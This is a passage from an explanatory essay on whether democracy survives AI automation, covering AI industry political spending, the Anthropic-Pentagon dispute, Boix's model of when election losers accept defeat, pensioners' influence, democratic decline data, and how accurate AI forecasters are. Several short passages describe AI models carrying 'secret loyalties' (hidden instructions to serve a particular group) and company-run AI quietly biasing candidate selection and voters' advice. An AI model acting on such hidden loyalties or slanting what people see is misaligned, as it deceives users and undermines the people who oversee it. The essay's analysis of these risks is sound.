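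The 2026 midterms do not prove that AI money is harmless. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress partly because of anger about data centres, although AI money had often backed Republicans in close races. But by late October only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, where it could have changed the outcome. Much of the rest went to candidates who were almost certain to win. White argues that this is a way to buy or reward loyalty, and it also makes a PAC's record look better. Election results cannot show whether the spending secures loyalty, because these candidates would have won anyway.

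Some of the money did not go to close races. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, part of White's tracker of technology money, lists more than $207 million from AI industry sources to 851 federal recipients. The politician with the largest sum was Donald Trump, with $42 million, though he was not on the ballot. Voters may also struggle to see who is paying. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

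The industry's main demand, a limit on state AI laws, has not fared well either. According to NOTUS, it failed twice in Congress in 2025 because members of both parties opposed it. In October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the owners can easily afford to try again. One per cent of a $1 trillion fortune would pay for the whole $79 million campaign 126 times.

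### Influence between elections

Companies can influence whoever wins an election, usually by lobbying, without having to choose the winner. Lobbying tends to work best on technical questions that few voters follow. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales' argument that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market. Similarly, a 2008 model by Acemoglu and Robinson shows how the elite in a newly democratic country can spend more on informal influence and so cancel out much of the change.

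AI could make that spending go further. In an interview with Qureshi, the researcher Rose Hadshar argued that money buys human effort rather slowly. A billionaire who wants 100,000 capable people to work on a political project has to find, persuade and manage them. Some will refuse, and others may talk to journalists. With AI, the billionaire could rent more computing power and run more copies of the same system. Computing power might run short, but the copies would not refuse to work on the project.

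Control of information could make this influence harder to notice. Hadshar describes a future America where elections continue but party officials use AI systems run by large technology companies to help select candidates. The systems favour people who approve of the companies' actions. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer voters more money, and most voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Companies could also slant the AI advisers that voters consult, but Hadshar thinks smaller groups, such as journalists and judges, may be more important checks on power. If they relied on AI to sort through more material than they could read, whoever controlled the AI could influence what they saw.

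A lot would have to go wrong for this scenario to happen. Parties would have to accept biased tools from companies with an obvious interest in the result, and rivals would have to fail to expose them. But it shows how the second step could happen without anyone cancelling an election or even breaking a law.

Governments may also come to depend on a few suppliers for their daily work. Suppose a tax office replaces most of its staff with one company's AI. If the company then threatens to withdraw the service, the office cannot simply call its old staff back, so the company would have the leverage over the state that the clerks once had. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that AI companies could launch "the equivalent of national strikes on countries" by denying them access to critical systems.

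The company's leverage depends on how easily the tax office could switch to another supplier. Carvalho accepts that this danger depends on how well the leading companies are protected from competition. The threat would be a nuisance if the office could move within a week to a rival's model that was nearly as good, but the government would probably negotiate if the move took two years. A government can reduce its dependence on any one company by using more than one supplier or by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though it would still need chips.

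### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who has the upper hand

In the most important conflict so far between an AI company and a government, the government has mostly prevailed. Anthropic wanted assurances that the American military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for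 Anthropic's speech.

Rule by a few could take two forms that are easy to confuse. Under company rule, officials would do what the owners of AI wanted because they needed the owners' money or systems. Under state rule through AI, officials would control the systems themselves and govern without needing the public or the consent of the companies. If companies already ruled, the Pentagon would have had to accept Anthropic's conditions. Instead, the government tried to remove the company's say over government use of AI, and one court limited how far it could go.

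The Pentagon was able to punish Anthropic partly because other companies sell similar models. Competition makes rule by companies less likely, but it also makes it easier for a government to find a supplier that will not refuse. This matters to citizens because one of the disputed uses was surveillance of them. Like soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, a company that can refuse an order is a check on the state. But voters did not choose Anthropic's managers and cannot remove them, and another company might use the same power to protect its profits.

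Safeguards that keep an AI company from seizing power can make it easier for a government to abuse its own. Hadshar gives the example of audits that look for secret loyalties in AI models, meaning hidden instructions to serve a particular person or group. Such audits could stop a company from using its models to seize power, but they could also stop a well-meaning company from adding a way to switch its models off if a government misused them. Similarly, government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company less likely but gives officials more control that they could abuse.

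Companies and governments might also merge their interests so closely that it would be hard to tell who was in charge. In Carvalho's scenario, governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary regulation. The companies buy up much of the economy and then become part of the security state. Amodei's concern about data centres involves a milder version, in which neither side wants to upset the other.

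### What rivalry between owners can do

The main reason to doubt that owners could rule is that they disagree with each other. They spent heavily on opposite sides in the midterms. By June, groups favouring faster development had spent $22 million and groups favouring safety had spent nearly $28 million (Fortune, 2026). Owners also compete for customers, staff and government contracts. Hadshar accepts that almost everybody would lose if power passed to a tiny group, including many people who are powerful now. An owner of supermarkets or oil fields has as much reason as a voter to fear a few unaccountable AI companies, and far more money to oppose them.

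Disagreements among AI owners may not be enough to protect workers. In Saint-Paul's model, oligarchs disagree about both AI and taxes, but when they settle these disagreements by bidding, workers get no redistribution because they have nothing to bid with. Real owners may also disagree on one policy and agree on another. Leading the Future and Public First disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but a donor to either could still oppose a heavy tax on AI profits.

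Rivalry helps ordinary people most when one side needs their support. The Whigs widened the British electorate in 1832 partly because they expected the new voters to favour them. An AI company that feared a rival's influence over the government might likewise back stronger courts, public audits or limits on campaign spending. It would have less reason to do so if votes no longer decided who governed, or if its rival was already too far ahead to stop.

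## Why elections might hold without economic leverage

Owners and politicians have a reason to court voters only while votes decide who governs. The best argument that democracy could survive automation is that votes could still decide who governs even if nobody needed the voters' work.

An election decides who may command the police, appoint ministers and spend public money, and each vote counts equally, whether the voter is an unemployed translator or the owner of the translation software. When a British prime minister loses an election, civil servants start taking instructions from the winner almost at once, partly out of duty and partly because each expects the others to do the same. An official who kept obeying the loser would be isolated and might be breaking the law. This shared expectation does not depend on voters having jobs, and it could long outlast the conditions that produced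 it.

But the losers have to go along with the result, and in an automated economy they might include the richest people in the country.

### When losers accept defeat

In Boix's account, people who lose an election accept the result if they expect to do better under elections than under a dictatorship, after allowing for what they would lose in imposing one. Suppose a party's supporters value a term in government at 100 and a term in opposition at 40. The party has just lost and has an even chance of winning next time. If it accepts defeat, its supporters can expect 40 now and 70 next term, or 110 in all. A coup with an even chance of success would bring them 200 over the two terms if it worked and nothing if it failed, an average of 100, so the party accepts defeat. It would do better to attempt the coup if its supporters valued a term in opposition at only 20, or if the coup's chance of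 success rose to 60 per cent.

Boix focuses on how much the rich lose when they are defeated in an election, since they are usually a minority. Elections threaten them more in a very unequal country and less if they can move their wealth abroad. The level of income also matters, because richer people value an extra dollar less and so mind taxes less.

AI would change all of these conditions in rich countries. Boix expects it to raise average income and to make wealth more mobile, since digital know-how is easier to move than a factory. Both changes would make the rich more willing to accept elections, while growing inequality would make them less willing. In a footnote, Boix adds that AI might plan an economy efficiently enough for the state to replace the market. Whoever won an election would then control far more of the economy, and losing would be much worse.

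### How growth could make redistribution cheap

Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year, $60 billion of which goes to the owners of capital, and voters want to tax the owners $20 billion. The tax would take a third of the owners' income. If AI then made the economy ten times as large and raised the owners' share to 90 per cent, they would receive $900 billion, and the same $20 billion would cost them about 2 per cent of their income. Even if voters demanded ten times as much, the owners would pay 22 per cent and keep $700 billion. An economy would grow tenfold in about 14 years at 18 per cent a year, the rate that Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario eventually reaches.

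Boix cites some evidence that prosperity has this effect. His working paper with Pablo Beramendi and Daniel Stegmueller covers every sovereign country since 1900 and finds that high levels of development cancel the harm that inequality does to democratic stability. The proposed explanation is that very wealthy people hardly feel an extra tax.

This explanation depends on the value of extra money falling quickly as people get richer. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. On that assumption, a 30 per cent tax hurts a billionaire as much as a shopkeeper, and growth doesn't make it easier to bear. Growth does make redistribution cheap if voters ask for fixed sums, such as enough for a decent home and good health care. But if they ask for a fixed share of income, the explanation works only if extra money loses its value to the owners faster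 than economists usually assume.

The owners would also compare the tax with the cost of ending elections. If elections cost them 22 per cent of their income in tax and a coup would cost them 40 per cent through strikes, mutinies and disorder, they have no reason to support a coup. Suppose growth reduced the tax to 5 per cent of their income, while automated repression reduced the cost of a coup to 2 per cent. The owners would then gain by ending elections, even though their tax rate was unusually low.

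The owners of AI might decide against supporting a dictator, because a dictator who no longer needs voters may not need the owners either. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the authorities arrested him in 2003, and he lost his oil company and spent ten years in prison. Owners who remember cases like this may accept a moderate tax in exchange for independent courts and a government they can help remove.

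### Whether politicians would respond in time

Boix argues that elections can also repair some of the damage that AI does to support for democracy, a process he calls "re-equilibration". Politicians who fear losing office respond to shocks that hurt voters, perhaps with retraining, cash support or rules that block some uses of AI. If these policies work, fewer people have a reason to turn against the system.

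A minority of voters can be enough to bring this about. Suppose a governing party won 53 per cent of the vote, and 15 per cent of voters then lose their jobs to AI. About half of them are the party's supporters. If half of those supporters switched to the opposition, the government would fall to about 49 per cent and could lose the next election. It would therefore have a strong reason to help people whose work no employer wants.

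Boix says this argument holds only if the shock is not too large or abrupt and politicians still answer to the public rather than to wealthy donors. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) describe how inequality and weak democracy could feed each other if those conditions fail, much as in Krugman's cycle. They think a shock such as mass unemployment could speed up this cycle and leave ordinary citizens with a permanently weaker voice.

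Which of these happens may depend largely on timing. In Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, wages collapse after about three years, which is less than one term of office in many countries. A government elected just before the collapse would have little time to react, and voters might have to wait a year or more to replace it. Slower change would give voters several elections to reject policies that did not work.

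Poorer countries would have fewer ways to respond. If factories move back to rich countries, as Boix expects, industrializing countries will lose jobs and growth just as their governments need money to support the unemployed. Their middle classes might shrink, and their democratic institutions are often already weaker. They might also have no growth to offset what redistribution costs the rich. Boix allows for a better outcome if AI makes machinery cheap, as happened with mobile phones, because even poor countries could then produce more for themselves.

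### What pensioners show about votes without work

Retired people are the closest democracies have to a large class of voters without economic leverage. Most do not work, so they cannot strike, yet they benefit greatly from government policy. Social Security, the main American pension programme, cost about $1.5 trillion in 2024, more than a fifth of the federal budget. The British government announced in 2024 that it would withdraw a winter heating payment from about ten million pensioners. It restored the payment to most of them within a year, even though it had a large parliamentary majority and did not have to hold an election until 2029.

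In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell shows that Social Security helped turn older Americans from one of the least politically active age groups into the most active. Pensions gave them money and let them retire, which gave them time. Because they depended on the programme, they followed what politicians said about it, and their shared interest gave organizations a large group to recruit. When politicians threatened to cut benefits, older people wrote to Congress in large numbers. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed a sharp cut for people who retired early, and within days the Senate voted 96–0 against it.

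Past contributions may explain some of this influence. Franklin Roosevelt defended funding Social Security through payroll taxes on the grounds that workers would feel they had earned their pensions, so "no damn politician" could abolish the programme. But past contributions give retired people a moral claim rather than economic leverage, since they cannot withdraw work they have already done. Benefits also do not closely follow contributions. Ida May Fuller, the first person to receive a monthly Social Security pension, paid in $24.75 and drew nearly $23,000 before she died at 100. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that workers have no contractual right to their benefits, so Congress could legally have cut them.

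Savings explain less of pensioners' political influence, although many older people own homes and shares, and wealthy people of any age tend to have more influence. If wealth were the main reason, richer pensioners should have led the defence of Social Security, but Campbell found that the programme had its strongest effect on the participation of poorer pensioners, who depended on it most.

Working relatives are a better explanation. Cutting pensions would also offend some workers, because many people in their forties would have to support their parents, and because they expect to need a pension themselves. Children also have working relatives, and will be workers themselves, yet the American federal government spends several times as much per older person as per child. State and local spending on schools narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Older people need more medical care, which accounts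 for part of the difference, but unlike children, they can also vote.

When the interests of workers and pensioners conflicted, pensioners often did better. In 1983 Congress raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, but only for people then in their mid-forties or younger. Those people had far more economic leverage than the retired, but many paid little attention to a change that was decades away.

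The vote has not protected everyone who depends on the state. Campbell found that Americans on welfare took part in politics even less than their low incomes would suggest, and attributed this to the demeaning process of proving that they qualified. In 1996 Congress ended their guarantee of cash assistance. An automated society might therefore do better to pay everyone an income as a right than to make people prove that they are poor, because having to prove it could make them less likely to defend the payment later.

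Pensioners show that voters can win large transfers without being able to withhold work. But their contests were over public money, in countries that still depend on workers. Pensioners alone have never had to force a defeated government out of office. The police officers, soldiers and officials who would refuse to serve a government that stayed after losing are mostly of working age, and the state needs them.

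### How long democracies have lasted

The best evidence that elections can endure is how rarely democracy has collapsed in rich countries. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization* (1997) that no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when income there was $6,055 per person in 1985 dollars. Boix counts 69 breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, of which half were in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, a third were in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none were in countries above $10,000.

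High income might simply go together with something else that protects democracy. Boix considers whether this is equality, in which case AI might remove the protection, but points out that growth has also nearly eliminated the extreme poverty that used to cause riots and coups. More than 90 per cent of people in Europe and North America now have incomes that would have put them in the top 5 per cent there in the early nineteenth century. A state made rich by AI could keep extreme poverty rare if it shared enough of the money.

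Rich democracies may have been stable because they depended on their citizens' work. This is harder to rule out because all of them, even Norway, did depend on it. AI could allow a country to be rich without that dependence.

The record has also weakened since 2007. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) lists Hungary among the democracies that broke down, and Hungary's income was well above Boix's $10,000. The paper counts a country as an autocracy if its elections are not free and fair enough, so its list of breakdowns includes cases where an elected leader gradually weakened the opposition and the press. Wealth may protect a democracy better against a coup than against this kind of decline.

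Boese and colleagues divide the survival of democracy into two stages: avoiding a substantial decline, and stopping one before democracy breaks down. Between 1900 and 2019, only 96 such declines began in 4,374 country-years of democracy, a risk of about 2 per cent a year. But at the average rate since 1993, 2.7 per cent a year, a democracy would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one decline within 40 years. Old and rich democracies face a much lower annual risk.

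Once a democracy begins to decline, it usually breaks down. Only 19 of the 84 declines that had ended by 2019 stopped before democracy broke down. Boese and colleagues found that strong courts and long experience of democracy helped countries both avoid a decline and survive one, while a strong legislature made no clear difference to either. They also found that wealth gives no protection once a decline has begun, but this is uncertain because so few rich democracies have begun to decline.

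More recent data are similar. V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy around the world, reported in January 2025 that since 1994 democracy had broken down in 41 of the 49 declines with a known outcome. About half of the countries where it broke down soon became democracies again. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) found in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that nearly 90 per cent of such recoveries since 1994 did not last five years. Laws and judges left by the previous government often obstructed reform, and new leaders were tempted to keep the extra powers they had inherited.

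The United States is now the most important case. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the country's liberal democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest one-year drop in American history. The report no longer classes the country as a liberal democracy, which requires effective checks on the government as well as free elections. The score for Congress's power to constrain the president fell by a third, while the scores for elections did not change. But most of the election scores are updated only in election years, so for 2025 they still described the 2024 vote.

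Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators argue in a commentary included in the report that it overstates the global decline in democracy, because 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in 2025. But they agree with the report about the size of the decline in the United States. Even after that decline, the opposition won control of Congress in November 2026, so elections could still take power from the president's party. How much that restrains the president will depend partly on how much of its own authority Congress can recover.

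### AI policy as a test in 2026

American AI policy is a test of whether a widely shared public wish becomes law. In October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Majorities of both parties' supporters said too fast. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports that poll and compares five surveys, all of which found more negative than positive views.

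Congress has not yet passed a major law in response. By 4 December 2026 its members had put forward three main proposals, which the publication Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
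|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

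Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters will have to reintroduce their proposals after the new Congress meets in January 2027. The president could veto any bill it passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

It is too early to say that voters have failed, because public concern has grown quickly and legislation is slow. Many people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may also still choose candidates for other reasons. Pensioners have been effective because they follow one programme closely and politicians expect them to vote on it. Voters worried about AI may be starting to do the same, since anger about data centres helped to decide the midterms.

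A law requiring stronger AI safeguards would not prove that votes work without economic leverage, because Americans still have jobs and pay most of the country's taxes. Part of the AI industry also supports such safeguards, so the law might pass with the help of some owners. Rich and poor share an interest in avoiding dangerous AI, so a heavy tax on AI profits would be a much harder test. But if Congress did nothing for years despite majority support, that would be a bad sign, because voters are unlikely to find it easier to get such laws passed once they have lost their leverage.

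### Institutions that nobody has yet defied

A fragile democracy can look healthy for years because nobody with enough power has tried to subvert it. Its citizens vote, its courts issue rulings and defeated governments leave office, just as they would in a robust democracy. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence of which kind a country has.

By 2012, Mali had held democratic elections for twenty years, and foreign observers considered it a model for Africa. Boese and colleagues describe how corruption, weak parties and a rebellion in the north had undermined its institutions. Soldiers overthrew the government that March, shortly before an election that should have led to the country's third peaceful transfer of power.

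South Korea's democracy survived a similar test. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Staff blocked the doors with furniture, some lawmakers climbed over the fence, and many of the soldiers held back from using force. Within about three hours, 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law, and the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office. The constitution gave parliament the right to hold that vote, but lawmakers had time to hold it partly because the soldiers hesitated. They might not have had that time if the troops had been machines that simply obeyed the president.

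## How AI forecasters work and how accurate they are

Elections give citizens control over policy only if voters can tell what a government's policies are likely to do. Experts have not always been a good guide. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going, which made him wonder what "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He later ran forecasting tournaments and found that a small number of people, many of them amateurs, predicted world events unusually well. These "superforecasters" are now the usual standard for judging AI forecasters.

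### How an AI forecaster reaches a number

Suppose a town wants to know whether a new bridge will open by the end of 2028. An AI forecaster first has to define "open", perhaps as the transport department confirming that cars can cross in both directions. It then looks for evidence, such as the builder's progress reports and the history of similar projects. If 8 of 20 similar bridges opened on time, 40 per cent is a reasonable first estimate. If this builder is two months behind, the system might lower that to 30 per cent.

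A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the system repeats the estimate and combines the results. If five attempts give 20, 25, 30, 35 and 60 per cent, the median is 30, and the unusually high 60 has little effect. Finally, the system can correct for its past errors. If only a quarter of the events it gave a 30 per cent chance have happened, it should lower this forecast to 25.

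The forecasting platform Metaculus runs simple AI forecasters, or bots, that follow most of these steps. Each bot searches the internet and adds what it finds to a prompt about 30 lines long. Following the prompt, the model writes down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The bot does this five times and combines the probabilities.

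More elaborate systems break the question into smaller ones, search for each separately and discard outdated results. They may also combine several models, which helps most when the models make different mistakes. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a weaker model can add more to a group than a stronger one that repeats the other models' errors.

### Calibration and the Brier score

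A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it calls 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time, but calibration alone does not make it useful. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the answer was yes for 33 per cent of the yes-or-no questions. A bot that answered "33 per cent" every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but it would not have helped anyone tell which events to expect.

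The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

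*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that forecasters get the best (lowest) average score by stating what they believe. If an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.16 on average, while an exaggerated forecast of 1 scores 0.20.

A Brier score means little by itself, because everyone gets good scores on easy questions. The bot that always forecast 33 per cent would have scored about 0.22 in the spring tournament. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind to judge models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 36 cents implies a chance of about 36 per cent. Other tests compare AI with people or with these prices.

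### AI against the best human forecasters

AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions whose answers become known within a few months. Some of the best evidence comes from Metaculus, because people and bots there answer the same questions at about the same time.

The spring tournament had 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters with excellent records answered 99 of them. Metaculus compared their combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

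The bot team gets a negative score if it gave a lower probability than the professionals did to what happened. If the bots gave that outcome 50 per cent and the professionals gave it 61 per cent, the bots score about −20. The latest results are in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
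| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The differences in 2026 are small enough to be chance. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. When Metaculus combined the forecasts of all 274 bots in the summer tournament, the result scored −12.1. Someone who averaged whatever forecasts they could find would therefore do much worse than someone who knew which bots had good records.

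ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives similar results. Half of its questions are about data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best AI's Brier score improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in the year to October 2025. That was still 0.017 behind the superforecasters, and the institute projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems probably already had. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

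Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new AI systems with superforecasters' predictions from July 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus results address much of this objection because its professionals worked together on current questions.

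*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026, AI bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to the public. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

### How much AI forecasters borrow from markets

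An AI forecaster can look accurate by repeating a market price, and ForecastBench shows its entrants a price for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

ForecastBench has also run simple models with and without the market price. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the market price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The models lacked the search tools that the leading systems use, so 51.5 is probably a poor guide to how well the best AI could forecast without a market. Its accuracy without one still needs testing, because no market covers the town's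 bridge or most of what a local council decides.

The Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions with the market's. Good Judgment reports that the AI did as well as the market but no better, and that it wrote in its reasoning for one meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

Prediction markets are a good but imperfect source. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before November's election. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101 (lower is better). One race was still undecided, but its result could not have changed who was ahead. Sixteen races is a very small sample, and no AI took part. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026),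 found that for most of the campaign, markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and similar data. They did better just before the election, when the polls had become stale.

A study of about a million forecasts from four platforms found them broadly calibrated but systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). An AI that relies on markets may repeat those biases.

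### People forecasting with AI help

Voters will mostly use AI forecasts alongside their own judgement, and trials suggest this can make their predictions more accurate. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions. Some could consult an AI assistant instructed to forecast like a superforecaster, while others had one instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen. Both groups were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than people with a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

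It is odd that the bad adviser helped so much, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out that the study does not identify the reason. Perhaps discussing a question with any capable model makes people think about it for longer, or perhaps participants ignored the adviser's overconfident numbers and used its facts.

How people use the AI may also matter. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reports a trial with 78 adults in 26 teams, 14 of which had an AI model. Some participants adopted the model's answer, some used it to check a guess they had already made, and others reasoned back and forth with it. The trial found that people's own abilities predicted success better than the model's benchmark results did. But participants chose how to use the AI, and their choices correlated with their abilities, so the trial cannot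 show that teaching people to use it differently would help.

These trials may not be a good guide to stronger AI. Combining a person's forecast with a model's is useful when each draws on information the other lacks, but if the model is a much better forecaster, the person's adjustments may only make its forecast worse.

### Why a conditional forecast does not measure a policy's effect

Most of these tests measure how well forecasters predict what will happen, but a voter choosing between two parties needs to know what each party's policies would cause. Comparing two conditional forecasts, one of what will happen if a policy passes and one of what will happen if it does not, can badly mislead the voter about the policy's effects, even if both forecasts are perfect.

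Suppose Congress is considering a jobs bill that would lower unemployment by 1 percentage point whatever else happened. There is a 50% chance of a recession. Congress would probably pass the bill in a recession and reject it otherwise. The table divides 100 equally likely futures by whether there is a recession and whether the bill passes.

| | Futures where the bill passes | Unemployment in them | Futures where it fails | Unemployment in them |
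|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 40 | 8% | 10 | 9% |
| No recession | 10 | 4% | 40 | 5% |
| All futures | 50 | 7.2% on average | 50 | 5.8% on average |

A perfect forecaster would predict 7.2 per cent unemployment if the bill passes and 5.8 per cent if it fails. The bill seems to raise unemployment by 1.4 points because it is more likely to pass in a recession, but it actually lowers unemployment by 1 point. A voter who relied on these forecasts would oppose a bill that reduces unemployment.

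In this example, the forecaster can solve the problem by comparing unemployment with and without the bill separately for each case. The rate is 8 per cent with the bill and 9 per cent without it in a recession, and 4 and 5 per cent otherwise, so the bill lowers unemployment in both cases. Real policies involve many such factors. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask people about but manageable for an AI. The forecaster would still have to choose the right factors, and it should not hold constant anything through which the policy works. If the bill creates jobs by increasing consumer spending, comparing only futures with the same spending would hide its effect.

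AI was worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year before Alexander's article. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If a bill has a 10 per cent chance of passing, there is a 90 per cent chance that forecasts about what happens after it passes can never be scored. And nobody can see what would have happened under the choice the government did not make.

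The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on from the same point to observe the effect directly. The game is much simpler than a real economy, but it could show how much less accurate AI is at predicting effects than at predicting events.

Randomized experiments allow a similar test in the real world. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) uses 43 survey experiments whose effects humans and AI had forecast in data collected by Hewitt and colleagues. In their larger set of 70 experiments, Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the actual effects. That is impressive for a model from 2023. But the experiments measured how people answered questions after reading different texts, and predicting those answers is very different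 from predicting how a tax will affect employment. Field experiments such as the property tax campaign in Kananga would be a better test, if researchers asked AI to predict the effects before anybody knew them.

### Forecasts years ahead

Many policies take longer to show results than these tests last. Metaculus's spring questions all had answers by May 2026, while flood defences might make no difference for ten years. Nobody can check a ten-year forecast from today's AI until 2036, and by then people will probably be using a different system.

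Even human forecasts that look a few years ahead have been tested very little. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. Current AI does not yet have a comparable record.

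Forecasters' past accuracy may not carry over to questions that depend on AI progress. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year, and AI then solved one. Events given a 5 per cent chance should sometimes happen, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. The same mistake would affect forecasts of how many jobs a retraining scheme could save.

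The most relevant test for questions about democracy has only just started. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts from three AI companies with those of Metaculus users and, for six events, political experts. The group also adjusts the experts' forecasts to correct for their pessimism. The outcomes could show whether AI predicts threats to American democracy better than experts do. The comparison will need care because one company made its forecasts on 16 June, while the experts had until 27 July and so could use more recent news.

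### Leaks, rare events and forecasts that change the outcome

In a backtest, researchers ask an AI about past events as if they had not happened yet, so they don't have to wait for results. But the answer may be in the model's training data, or its search may return an article published after the event. Telling the model to ignore this information does not reliably work. Metaculus and ForecastBench avoid the problem by asking about future events.

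Backtests can also be unfair to AI. A market price from the day before an election reflects news that is missing from a model's older training data. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore compares each model with the market price on the date its training data ends. For the four models with the oldest data, about 55 of the 208 questions had no market price that early.

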